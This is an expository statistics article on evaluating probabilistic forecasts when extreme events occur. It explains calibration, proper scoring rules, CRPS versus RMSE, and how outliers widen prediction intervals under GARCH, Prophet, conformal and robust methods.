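# Scoring probabilistic forecasts when extreme events occur: prediction intervals, CRPS and RMSE

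## What is a probabilistic forecast, and what makes a score for it honest?

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible values of an uncertain quantity instead of naming a single value. Weather services issue such forecasts for wind and rain, central banks for inflation, and electricity companies for demand. To compare them, statisticians use scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a forecast and its outcome into one number. Extreme values make the comparison harder because a single one can change both later forecasts and their scores.

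### Tomorrow's electricity use as a distribution

A point forecast of a household's electricity use tomorrow is one number, say 20 kilowatt-hours (kWh). A *predictive distribution*, issued before the day begins, assigns a probability to each range of amounts the household might use. It can be written as a cumulative distribution function $F$, where $F(x)$ is the probability that use is $x$ or less, or as a density $f$, which is high where the probability is concentrated. *Quantiles* are given by the inverse of $F$. The 90% quantile is the amount that tomorrow's use will be at or below with probability 90%, and the 50% quantile is the median.

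A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The usual "central" 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile. With invented but plausible numbers, the household's interval might run from 9 to 46 kWh, with a median of 20. It extends much further above the median than below it because use cannot fall below zero, while a cold day with visitors and electric heaters can double it. This skew also raises the mean to about 22 kWh.

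Many models produce simulated outcomes instead of a formula for $F$. A set of simulated outcomes that represents the distribution is called an *ensemble*. With 1,000 simulations of tomorrow, the 25th lowest outcome is roughly the 2.5% quantile. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes how weather services build ensembles by running a numerical model many times from slightly different estimates of the current atmosphere. The *spread* of a predictive distribution is its width, usually measured by its standard deviation. For the invented household, it is about 10 kWh.

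Electricity use in real households is skewed in the same way. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, studied five years of daily meter readings from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. Most readings lie between 5 and 50 kWh, but the largest is 178 kWh.

### Outliers with different causes

An outlier is an observation far from the bulk of the data, whatever produced it. A forecaster's response should depend on the cause, and the Erbil record includes outliers with different causes.

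Some outliers are recording errors. On five dates, solar irradiance in the accompanying weather data was near 90 kilowatts per square metre, about sixty times the physical maximum at ground level. Neupane treated these values as logger faults and replaced them by interpolating between neighbouring days. Replacing them was right because they never occurred, and a model trained on them would allow for impossible levels of irradiance.

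Other outliers are real but one-off. In one house, consumption stayed close to zero for about two months in mid-2021, most likely because the supply failed or the home stood empty. Neupane kept such periods in the data and flagged them, so that the analysis could check how much they mattered. Deleting them would falsify the record, but they should not widen the forecast for every ordinary day. If the forecaster knows that the family is leaving next week, next week's forecast should reflect that.

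Some extremes recur. Another of the Erbil homes used more than 100 kWh on many days. Those days are part of how that household behaves, and a forecaster who removes them will issue intervals that are too narrow when the local network carries the most load. Recurring extremes are closest to what statisticians mean by an extreme event. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) notes that the literature has no single definition and follows the common practice of treating observations in the tails of the distribution as extreme.

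These categories are harder to tell apart than the examples suggest. An event that appears once in five years of data may be a one-off or may happen every five years, and the data alone cannot settle which. Long spells of near-zero use look like one-offs in a single home but fairly routine across 38 homes. Recording errors can also look like ordinary values. On 68% of dates in the Erbil weather record, at least one temperature value recurs exactly on two or more other dates, which suggests that someone filled gaps by copying a year of data.

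### Calibration and sharpness

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster issues 95% intervals for many days, about 95% of the outcomes should fall inside them. The share that does is called the coverage. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasting and comparative model assessment, with focus on extreme events* (Lerch, 2016) recommends using coverage to check calibration and average interval width to measure sharpness. Gneiting and colleagues describe the aim of forecasting as making the distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

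Their simulation shows why calibration is not enough. Each day's outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, where $\mu$ is drawn anew each day from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The "ideal" forecaster knows $\mu$ each day and forecasts the correct distribution. The "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes, and so forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every day. Over 10,000 days, the 90% intervals of the ideal forecaster covered 90.0% of outcomes and those of the climatological forecaster covered 90.7%, so both are calibrated. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 wide on average and the climatological forecaster's were 4.65, which makes the climatological forecasts much less informative.

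For the opposite failure, suppose a third forecaster also knows $\mu$ but reports half the correct standard deviation. The 90% intervals are then 1.64 wide, half the width of the ideal forecaster's, and cover only 59% of outcomes. *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) warns that a model built only for sharpness ends up close to a single-number forecast, which looks precise but leaves out the real risks.

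A forecast can also be calibrated on average but fail on particular days. The climatological forecaster's interval always runs from about −2.33 to 2.33, which covers 98% of outcomes on days when $\mu$ is 0 but only 63% on days when $\mu$ is 2. The extra coverage on quiet days offsets the shortfall on unusual ones, so overall coverage looks fine.

A fuller check than coverage uses every quantile at once. For each day the evaluator records $F(y)$, the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they pile up at both ends, the forecast distributions are usually too narrow, and if they pile up in the middle, the distributions are usually too wide. Like coverage, though, this check can fail to separate better forecasters from worse ones. In the simulation it could not distinguish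 the ideal forecaster from the climatological one, or from two others that the researchers had deliberately made faulty.

Nor does a gap between stated and observed coverage prove that a forecast is badly calibrated. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, pose the case of 90% intervals for electricity demand that cover only 85% of a test period. Their intervals have a fixed half-width, taken from the sizes of past errors in a calibration period. If errors on different days were independent, with 400 days for calibration and 100 for testing, the standard error of the coverage would be

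$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{400}+\tfrac{1}{100}\right)} \approx 3.4 \text{ percentage points},$$

and a shortfall of five points would be 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence. Demand errors tend to persist, however. A cold week can produce several misses in a row, so 100 days carry less information than 100 independent cases and the standard error grows. Zhai and colleagues derive a way to estimate it from blocks of consecutive days.

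### Proper scores

A scoring rule $S(F, y)$ gives a penalty to a forecast $F$ once the outcome $y$ is known, and lower is better. Suppose the forecaster believes that the outcome follows a distribution $G$. The score is *proper* if, for every alternative $F$ and whatever $G$ may be,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(G, Y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(F, Y).$$

In words, no report has a better expected score for the forecaster than $G$ itself. The score is *strictly* proper if every other report does worse on average. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

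A yes/no event is enough to see how an improper score goes wrong. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, use rain tomorrow; the arithmetic is the same for the event that the household uses more than 28 kWh. Let $q$ be the probability the forecaster believes, $p$ the probability the forecaster issues, and $X$ equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. An apparently reasonable penalty is the absolute error $|p - X|$. The Brier score squares the difference, $(p - X)^2$. With a belief of $q = 20\%$, the expected penalties are:

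| Probability issued | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% (the honest report) | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Under the absolute error, the expected penalty $q + p(1 - 2q)$ is a straight line in $p$, so the forecaster does best by announcing 0 when the belief $q$ is below one half and 1 when it is above. A forecaster judged by this score would therefore never warn of an event with less than an even chance, which includes most extreme events. The expected Brier score is $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$. The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when $p = q$, so the expected score is lowest when the forecaster reports the belief itself.

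Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, argue for proper scores on grounds of consistency, which matters even when no one is tempted to lie. Under an improper score, a wrong forecast can be expected to score better than the distribution the outcomes actually come from. A researcher who uses such a score to choose between two computer models can therefore keep picking the worse one, however much data comes in.

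One of their examples extends squared error to the whole predictive distribution by averaging, over that distribution, the squared distance between the outcome and each value. If the forecaster's mean is right, the expected score is the true variance plus the variance of the forecast, so reporting any spread only makes the expected score worse. For the household with a spread of 10 kWh, the honest distribution has an expected score of 200, while a forecast that puts all its probability on the mean has an expected score of 100. Squared error applied only to the mean of the distribution, as in the root mean squared error (RMSE), is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores the spread.

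For a quantity such as demand, one of the two most common strictly proper scores is the *log score*,

$$\mathrm{LogS}(F, y) = -\log f(y),$$

minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the value that occurred. The other is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole function $F$ with the outcome. The log score depends on nothing but the density at the outcome, and it is infinite if the forecast ruled that outcome out. In the simulation of Gneiting and colleagues the ideal forecaster averaged 1.41 and the climatological forecaster 1.75. The forecaster who halves the standard deviation would average about 2.23, worse than both, despite having the narrowest intervals. Some authors flip the sign so that higher is better, which changes nothing except how to read their tables.

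Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution scores best in the long run. Real forecasts are all imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank them differently even with unlimited data. Choosing a proper score therefore means deciding which imperfections matter for the forecast's intended use.

### Point forecasts as summaries

People often want a single number, or point forecast, that summarizes the predictive distribution. For the household, this could be the mean of 22 kWh, the median of 20 kWh, or, for someone sizing a cable, the 97.5% quantile of 46 kWh. All three are correct summaries, but each suits a different purpose.

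Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed what happens when nobody says which summary is wanted. He simulated 100,000 days of a highly volatile asset price and three forecasters. The statistician knows the process and reports the true mean for each day. The optimist always says 5 and the pessimist always says 0.05. A fourth forecaster has the statistician's knowledge but also knows the error measure in advance, and reports the best number for it. Their average errors were:

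| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Statistician who knows the measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Relative error here is the absolute error divided by the forecast, which favours high forecasts. Among the first three, the pessimist narrowly wins on absolute error and the optimist on relative error, though neither knows anything about that day. The statistician's forecast is still sound, because the mean is the best report under squared error. Under absolute error, the best report is the median, which for this very skewed price is only 0.455 times the mean.

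An error measure is *consistent* for a summary, such as the mean, if forecasters minimise their expected error by reporting that summary of the distribution they believe in. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. For a quantile at level $\alpha$, the standard choice is the pinball loss, which adds $\alpha$ for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and $1-\alpha$ for each unit by which it falls short. At the 97.5% level, a kilowatt-hour of demand above the forecast is therefore penalised 39 times as heavily as a kilowatt-hour below it, which is why the best forecast is as high as 46. When the measure is consistent for the reported summary, scoring the point forecast is also a proper way to score the distribution behind it, as Lerch and colleagues note, though generally not a strictly proper one.

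A mismatch between what a model is trained to predict and what its score rewards matters more when the data are more skewed. In the Erbil homes the mean lies above the median, and Neupane points out that a model trained to predict the mean will therefore systematically overshoot the median. Absolute error rewards predicting the median, so it will penalize this model for predicting the mean, as it was trained to do.

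## How does one extreme observation widen the intervals that follow?

Forecasters have to estimate the spread of a predictive distribution from past data, so an extreme observation widens the prediction intervals issued after it, including those for ordinary days. How much wider they become, and for how long, depends on how the method estimates the spread.

### Standard deviations of past data

The simplest method issues the mean of recent data plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations as a 95% interval, which is right if the data are normal. Suppose that 99 past values have mean 0 and variance 1, and that a hundredth value equals 10. The mean of all 100 is 0.1 and their variance is

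$$\frac{99 \times 1 + 10^2}{100} - 0.1^2 = 1.98,$$

so the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.41. The 95% interval becomes 0.1 ± 2.76 instead of ±1.96, which is 41% wider. If ordinary values still follow a standard normal distribution, the new interval covers 99.4% of them.

One extreme value can widen the intervals considerably because the variance depends on its squared distance from the mean. An outlier $k$ standard deviations out raises the variance of $n$ values by roughly $k^2/n$ times its original value. An outlier 10 standard deviations out would therefore widen the interval by only about 5% in a sample of 1,000, but would double it in a sample of 30. This affects forecasters most when they use a short rolling window to follow changes in the spread. Their intervals stay wide until the outlier leaves the window, then narrow abruptly even if nothing unusual happens that day.

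The widened distribution is too wide for ordinary days, yet it still practically rules out another extreme. A value of 10 now lies seven standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a value at least that high is about one in a trillion, although one has just occurred in 100 observations. If such values occur about once in 100 days, a good forecast would keep the middle of the distribution almost as it was before the extreme and put about 1% of its probability far out in the tail.

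Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, simulated series whose level jumps once, by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70% of the way through the history. They then used several forecasting methods to produce 80% intervals for the next 12 steps. Intervals from the classical statistical methods, including ARIMA and exponential smoothing, covered 96.6% to 99.9% of the outcomes because the jump had inflated the variance estimates. Those from TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google pretrained on many other series, covered 82.8% to 88.9% and were about half as wide. TimesFM-3 also had the best interval score, which is the width of an interval plus a penalty for outcomes outside it. The jump is a permanent change of level, not an isolated outlier, and the data are simulated, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a single bad day in a real series.

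### Variance that depends on recent shocks

Many series, financial ones especially, alternate between calm and turbulent spells. The GARCH(1,1) model reproduces this by letting tomorrow's variance depend on today's shock, meaning the gap between today's outcome and its predicted mean:

$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + a\,\varepsilon_t^2 + b\,\sigma_t^2.$$

Take $\omega = 0.05$, $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.85$. Ebrahim and colleagues used the same $a$ and $b$, which they describe as a standard benchmark in volatility forecasting. The long-run variance is $0.05/(1-0.95) = 1$. If the variance is at that level when a shock of 5 arrives, the next step's variance is

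$$0.05 + 0.10 \times 25 + 0.85 \times 1 = 3.40.$$

The standard deviation jumps to 1.84, so the next interval is 84% wider than the last. In forecasts made at that point for later steps, the variance's excess over its long-run value is multiplied by $a + b = 0.95$ at each step, so it halves in $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.95$, or about 13.5 steps.

| Steps after the shock | Forecast variance | Standard deviation | Extra interval width |
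|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 1.84 | 84% |
| 14 | 2.23 | 1.49 | 49% |
| 28 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 27% |
| 60 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 6% |

If the shock was a one-off, updating the model at every step brings the intervals back to normal faster. The new squared shocks then average 1, less than the variance in the model, so the excess variance is multiplied by 0.85 at each step instead of 0.95 and halves in about four steps. A month-ahead forecast issued the morning after the shock can't use these updates.

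Macroeconomists often use stochastic volatility models that have no such decay. In these models the logarithm of the variance follows a random walk, which has no tendency to return to an earlier level, so they treat every rise in volatility as permanent. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, examined how this affects forecasts after April 2020, when US payroll employment fell by about 15% in one month, nearly 16 times the largest previous monthly fall. They argue that extreme observations usually reflect short-lived spikes in volatility, so a model that extends the spike indefinitely overstates uncertainty about the months that follow.

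### Outliers fitted as trend changes

Prophet, an open-source forecasting tool, models a series as seasonal patterns plus a trend that can bend at certain dates. It builds intervals by simulating futures in which the trend bends about as often and as sharply as it did in the past. Facebook's documentation for Prophet shows how outliers affect these intervals, using the logarithm of visits to the Wikipedia page on the programming language R, which includes a block of bad data in 2010. Prophet can fit these values only by bending the trend sharply and then bending it back. The central forecast for the next three years still looks reasonable, but the intervals are far too wide because the simulated futures contain bends of similar size.

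Fitting an outlier as a trend change is particularly damaging because it alters the slope, and the error from a wrong slope grows with every step ahead. Prophet's intervals therefore widen with the forecast horizon, whereas the GARCH interval is widest immediately after the shock and then narrows.

Facebook advises deleting the bad values, which is easy because Prophet can fit a series with gaps. A second example in the documentation has a group of extreme values in June 2015. Prophet fits these as part of the seasonal pattern, so the distortion recurs in the forecast indefinitely, and this time the central forecast is wrong.

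### Rescaled inputs

Neural networks that forecast many different series usually need them on the same scale. A common procedure, reversible instance normalization, subtracts the mean of the input window and divides by its standard deviation. The network forecasts in these units, and the procedure then multiplies the result by the same standard deviation and adds the mean back. TimesFM-3 uses a version of this, according to Ebrahim and colleagues.

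An outlier in the window affects the forecast through the multiplier. With the 100 values from the first example, the multiplier is 1.41 instead of 1, so a network that returned the same normalized distribution in both cases would produce an interval 41% wider.

Networks need not behave this way. After normalization, the 99 ordinary values in that window have a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1, and a network could learn in training to predict a narrower distribution for such windows. Nixtla, which makes the NeuralForecast software library, warns in a tutorial that outliers distort a dataset's mean and standard deviation, but does not measure the effect on forecast spread. The closest evidence comes from the simulation with the jump in level, where TimesFM-3's intervals covered too many outcomes, though far fewer than those of the classical methods. Ebrahim and colleagues treat the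 model as a black box, so they cannot tell from their results whether normalization caused the excess.

They also tested isolated outliers by shifting about 3% of the points in each history by four to six robust standard deviations. TimesFM-3's point forecasts were more accurate than those of automatically selected ARIMA models, by 14% and 10% on the two kinds of seasonal series. This is reassuring about the centre of the forecast distribution, but it doesn't show how outliers affect the width.

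### Quantiles of past errors

Split conformal prediction builds intervals around any point forecast without estimating a standard deviation. The forecaster sets aside $n$ past cases that the model did not train on and sorts the model's absolute errors on them from smallest to largest. For an interval with an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, the half-width is the error at rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The interval then covers a new outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

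With 100 past errors and a 95% interval, the half-width is the 96th smallest error, so making the largest error a thousand times larger does not change the interval. Up to four errors can be arbitrarily large without setting the width. With a fifth, the 96th smallest error is itself an outlier, and the half-width jumps to its size.

Zhang, Zhang and He (2026) derived a general limit on this widening in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*. If a share $\delta$ of the past errors comes from some other, arbitrary source, and $\delta$ is below $\alpha$, the width is set at worst by the $(1-\alpha)/(1-\delta)$ quantile of the clean errors instead of their $1-\alpha$ quantile. Once $\delta$ reaches $\alpha$, the widening has no limit. The table applies this to 95% intervals when the ordinary errors are standard normal and every outlier equals 10, and compares the result with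 intervals based on the standard deviation.

| Share of outliers | Extra width, standard deviation | Extra width, error quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 5% |
| 3% | 97% | 18% |
| 4% | 119% | 31% |
| 5% | 139% | 410% |

So the quantile method performs much better than the other until the outliers use up the allowed misses, after which it performs much worse. In simulations with 5,000 past errors and 90% intervals, Zhang and colleagues found that the widening grew sharply as the share of outliers approached 10%. They also added milder contamination, such as shifted means or noisier outcomes, to four real datasets. There the widening mostly stayed below the worst case, but in several settings it also rose steeply near 10%.

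Extreme errors widen the intervals, but checking coverage of ordinary cases does not reveal this. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, proved that when the contaminating errors tend to be larger than the ordinary ones, coverage of ordinary cases stays at or above the target, however many contaminating errors there are. They could give no such guarantee when the contaminating errors are smaller, since these can make the interval too narrow.

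Both analyses assume that outliers fall independently among the past cases. In time series, outliers tend to cluster, so a window can reach the limit even when the average share of outliers is below it. Five consecutive days of extreme heat in a 100-day window are enough to set the width of a 95% interval, even if they are the only such days that year.

A shorter window reaches the limit sooner but also drops old errors sooner. Statnett, the operator of Norway's power grid, tested 80% intervals based on the latest 20 quarter-hourly errors in forecasts of the flow on power cables to Denmark. On one day, the forecast became perfect at about 06:30, but the interval did not narrow until around 11:30, when the old errors had left the window. Over about 58 days, these intervals covered only 56% of the outcomes, the lowest of ten methods, while plain conformal intervals based on a fixed set of errors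 covered 80%. Statnett's test was not about extreme events, but it shows that intervals based on recent errors can stay wide after large errors end and stay too narrow when they begin.

Occasional very wide intervals are also easy to miss in published results. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) reports the median width of its intervals because the mean is sensitive to the extreme widths that some methods produce after a brief burst of volatility or a single failed forecast. The median summarizes a typical day fairly well, but it barely reflects the extreme widths that matter here.

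### When a wider forecast is right

A wider forecast is right if the event has made large errors more likely in the period that the forecast covers, for example because a crisis is continuing. If the event could recur at any time but is no more likely tomorrow than it was last month, every forecast needs a heavier tail, but the middle of the distribution should hardly change.

As in the Erbil homes, the data alone are rarely enough to answer either question. If a value like 10 has occurred once in 100 independent observations, a 95% confidence interval for its true frequency runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or from once in several thousand days to about once in 20 days. The forecaster has to draw on knowledge of the cause.

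During the pandemic, the cause of the extreme observations was known and clearly not over. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) used a vector autoregression, a model that predicts several variables from their past values, to estimate the size of the shocks to the US economy. The standard deviation of the shocks in March, April and May 2020 was about 17, 70 and 20 times its earlier level. When they treated these months as ordinary data, the estimated dynamics became explosive. When they dropped the months, the estimates were sensible, but the forecast intervals were far too narrow. They concluded that dropping extreme months may be acceptable for estimating a model's parameters, but that in forecasting it "vastly underestimates uncertainty". They softened this to "may underestimate uncertainty" in the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression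 after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022).

Wider intervals also improved scores during the pandemic. *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020) forecasts economic growth in four countries with a model built from many decision trees, and attributes the model's good log scores to predictive distributions that widened promptly when the pandemic began. The model's RMSE, which ignores spread, was less consistently favourable. *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (2023) reports a longer test on US data, from 1977 to 2022. It attributes part of its model's advantage to outliers in the training data, which raise the probability that the forecast gives to similar outliers later. A model that cannot represent outliers underestimates the probability of tail events.

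Widening the intervals is wrong after a recording error or a one-off event whose cause no longer exists. It is also wrong when the method spreads the extra probability over the wrong values, as the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.41 does. That forecast would be poor even if values of 10 recurred.

### Removing, down-weighting or explaining the outlier

Deleting extreme observations is suitable for recording errors, but deleting real events makes prediction intervals cover too few outcomes. Suppose extreme values occur on 1% of days and the forecaster deletes them all before fitting. The 95% intervals will then cover about 94% of outcomes, a shortfall few evaluators would notice. The 99.9% intervals will cover only about 98.9%, so they will miss 11 times as often as they should.

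Carriero and colleagues saw the same effect in macroeconomic forecasts. When they treated extreme months as missing data, the predictive distributions could be considerably tighter than those from models that allow for outliers. In a 2021 working paper with the same title, Carriero, Clark and colleagues called these distributions "strikingly tight" and explained that the approach ignores uncertainty about when outliers will occur.

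Removing an outlier has one advantage over only reducing its weight in estimation. If the outlier is the latest observation, the next forecast starts from it. In a model where each value is on average 0.9 times the one before, a latest value of 10 gives a forecast of about 7.3 three steps ahead, even if the outlier had no influence on the estimate of 0.9. Treating the value as missing removes this effect too, which is useful if the value was an error or a temporary spike, but harmful if it reflected a real change in the level of the series.

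Robust scale estimates keep the data but limit the influence of any one value. A common choice is the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.48 to match the standard deviation of normal data. In the first example, the outlier raises it by only about 1%. The same statistic can be used to rescale a neural network's inputs. Nixtla recommends another robust method, a training loss that is less sensitive to large errors. Like removal, robust estimates leave out almost all information about how often extremes occur and how large they are. They also respond slowly to a real increase in spread, because a median changes little until the new conditions fill a good part of the window.

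A heavy-tailed distribution can limit how much one outlier inflates the estimate of scale while still allowing for another extreme. A normal distribution gives practically no probability to values ten or more scale units from the centre, whereas a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom puts about one value in 500 that far out. Because an outlier is more plausible under the heavy-tailed distribution, the estimated scale doesn't need to increase as much to fit it.

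How well a heavy-tailed model limits an outlier's influence depends on how heavy its tails are. Desgagné (2015), in *Robustness to Outliers in Location–Scale Parameter Model Using Log-Regularly Varying Distributions*, distinguishes partial robustness, where an outlier's influence stays limited, from whole robustness, where it shrinks to zero as the outlier moves further away. The median is only partially robust. If the data are 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and four enormous values, the median is 50, at the edge of the ordinary data, while a wholly robust estimate would be near 30. Desgagné proved that distributions with extremely heavy tails, which decay at a logarithmic rate, give whole robustness for both the centre and the scale, provided the ordinary values outnumber the outliers on each side.

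Heavy tails alone do not separate a spike from a lasting increase in volatility, so Carriero and colleagues combined them with an outlier term. Each month, every variable has a small probability of an outlier, which multiplies its volatility by a factor between 2 and 20 for that month only. The model can then attribute April 2020 largely to this temporary factor, and its forecasts remain wider than before the pandemic but less extreme than those of the standard volatility model. In forecasts for 1975 to 2017, the combined model was modestly more accurate than the standard one because of its gains in turbulent periods. The standard model fitted the calm years from 1985 to 2007 better.

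Confidence levels beyond the range of the past errors also need a model of the tail. With fewer than 999 past errors, a 99.9% conformal interval needs a rank higher than the number of errors, so no finite interval has the promised coverage. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the general form of this limit. One solution is to fit a distribution from extreme value theory to the largest errors and extrapolate. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) compared such intervals with classical conformal ones at levels up to 99.99%. The extrapolated intervals covered significantly more outcomes at levels above 95%, and at 99.9% they were not excessively wider. During some parts of the year they were narrower. A forecaster who has deleted the extreme errors cannot use this method, because it is fitted to them.

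When the cause of an extreme observation is known in advance, the forecaster can give it to the model as an input. A label for public holidays, storm warnings or planned outages lets the model learn a separate spread for those days without changing the spread for other days. In Statnett's comparison, inputs that indicate when errors will be large improved the intervals, though these inputs were mostly market conditions and cable capacity, not rare events. Conformal intervals of constant width and intervals from a model that used the inputs both covered 80% of outcomes, but the model's intervals were narrower, averaging 151 megawatts instead of 175, and had a lower interval score, 218 instead of 300.

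A label for a rare event is based on few past examples, sometimes only one. Lenza and Primiceri knew exactly which months to mark and could estimate from the data how large the shocks had been, but in mid-2020 they could not know how fast volatility would fall. They assumed that its excess over the normal level would shrink by about 20% a month. Volatility in May 2020 was 20 times normal, so under that assumption it would still be more than twice normal a year later. The width of their longer-range forecast intervals therefore depended mainly on judgement.

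## What do the CRPS and the RMSE each reward?

If an outlier widens later forecasts but leaves the mean of each predictive distribution unchanged, their root mean squared error (RMSE) stays the same. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rises when a distribution is too wide, but usually only by a few percent.

### The RMSE and the mean

For point forecasts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the RMSE and the mean absolute error (MAE) are

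$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i - y_i|.$$

If the outcome has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the expected squared error of a forecast $x$ is $s^2 + (x-\mu)^2$, which is lowest when $x$ is the mean. Because the errors are squared, an error of 200 counts 400 times as much as an error of 10, compared with 20 times as much in the MAE.

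Suppose demand is 100 on 95% of days and 300 on the other 5%, and nobody can predict which days will be peaks. A point forecast of 100 is wrong by 200 on peak days, so its MAE is 10 and its RMSE is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 200^2} = 44.7$. A point forecast of 110 is wrong by 10 on ordinary days and by 190 on peak days, so its MAE is $9.5 + 9.5 = 19$ and its RMSE is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 10^2 + 0.05 \times 190^2} = 43.6$.

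The MAE strongly favours 100, the median, and the RMSE slightly favours 110, the mean. A supplier who has to buy a year's energy in advance needs the mean, because buying 100 a day would leave a shortfall of about 9%. Someone describing a typical day needs the median, because demand is never 110. Neither number shows that demand triples on one day in 20. The RMSE would be 43.6 for any predictive distribution with a mean of 110, however wide or narrow.

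Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2021) point out in *Forecast verification* that the RMSE is not strictly a scoring rule, because the square root is taken after averaging. This matters when combining scores, since two weeks with RMSEs of 3 and 4 have a joint RMSE of 3.54, not 3.5. On the same set of cases, though, the RMSE always ranks forecasts in the same order as the mean squared error.

### The CRPS as a sum over thresholds

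The CRPS compares the cumulative distribution $F$ of the forecast with a step function that is 0 below the outcome $y$ and 1 from $y$ upward:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

At each threshold $x$, the forecast gives a probability $F(x)$ that the outcome will be $x$ or less. The Brier score for that yes/no event is the squared difference between $F(x)$ and what happened, coded as 1 if the outcome was $x$ or less and 0 otherwise. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds.

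In the demand example, the honest forecast assigns a probability of 95% to a demand of 100 and 5% to a demand of 300, so $F$ is 0.95 everywhere between them. On an ordinary day, demand is below every threshold in that range, and the CRPS is $(0.95-1)^2 \times 200 = 0.5$. On a peak day, demand is above every threshold in that range, and the CRPS is $0.95^2 \times 200 = 180.5$. The average CRPS is $0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 180.5 = 9.5$.

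If the outcomes really follow a distribution $G$, the expected score of any forecast $F$ exceeds the expected score of $G$ by

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - G(x)\big)^2\,dx.$$

This is never negative, so the CRPS is proper, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the CRPS is strictly proper. It also shows how much each mistake raises the expected score. A forecaster who gives the peak a probability $p$ instead of 5% has an expected CRPS of $9.5 + 200(p-0.05)^2$. This equals 10 if the forecaster ignores the peaks ($p=0$) or doubles their probability ($p=0.1$).

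A difference of 5% between the honest forecast and one that rules out every peak is small. The log score, applied here to probabilities instead of densities, averages 0.199 for the honest forecast and 0.215 for the one that doubles the probability of a peak. For the forecast that rules peaks out, it becomes infinite as soon as one occurs.

### The CRPS as a distance

An equivalent formula uses two independent draws, $X$ and $X'$, from the predictive distribution:

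$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|.$$

The first term is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast, and it is subtracted so that forecasters aren't penalized for reporting their real uncertainty. Without it, a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the median. Bröcker and Smith describe an improper score that is similarly lowest for a forecast concentrated on the mean.

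For an honest forecast, the outcome is another draw from the same distribution. The expected value of the first term is therefore $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$, and half of it remains after the subtraction. The expected CRPS of an honest forecast is thus half the mean distance between two draws, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives. In the demand example, two draws differ with probability $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$, and when they differ, they are 200 apart. Their mean distance is 19, and half of that is again 9.5.

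*Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) identifies the two terms with calibration and sharpness. The match is only rough, since the first term also depends on the forecast's width.

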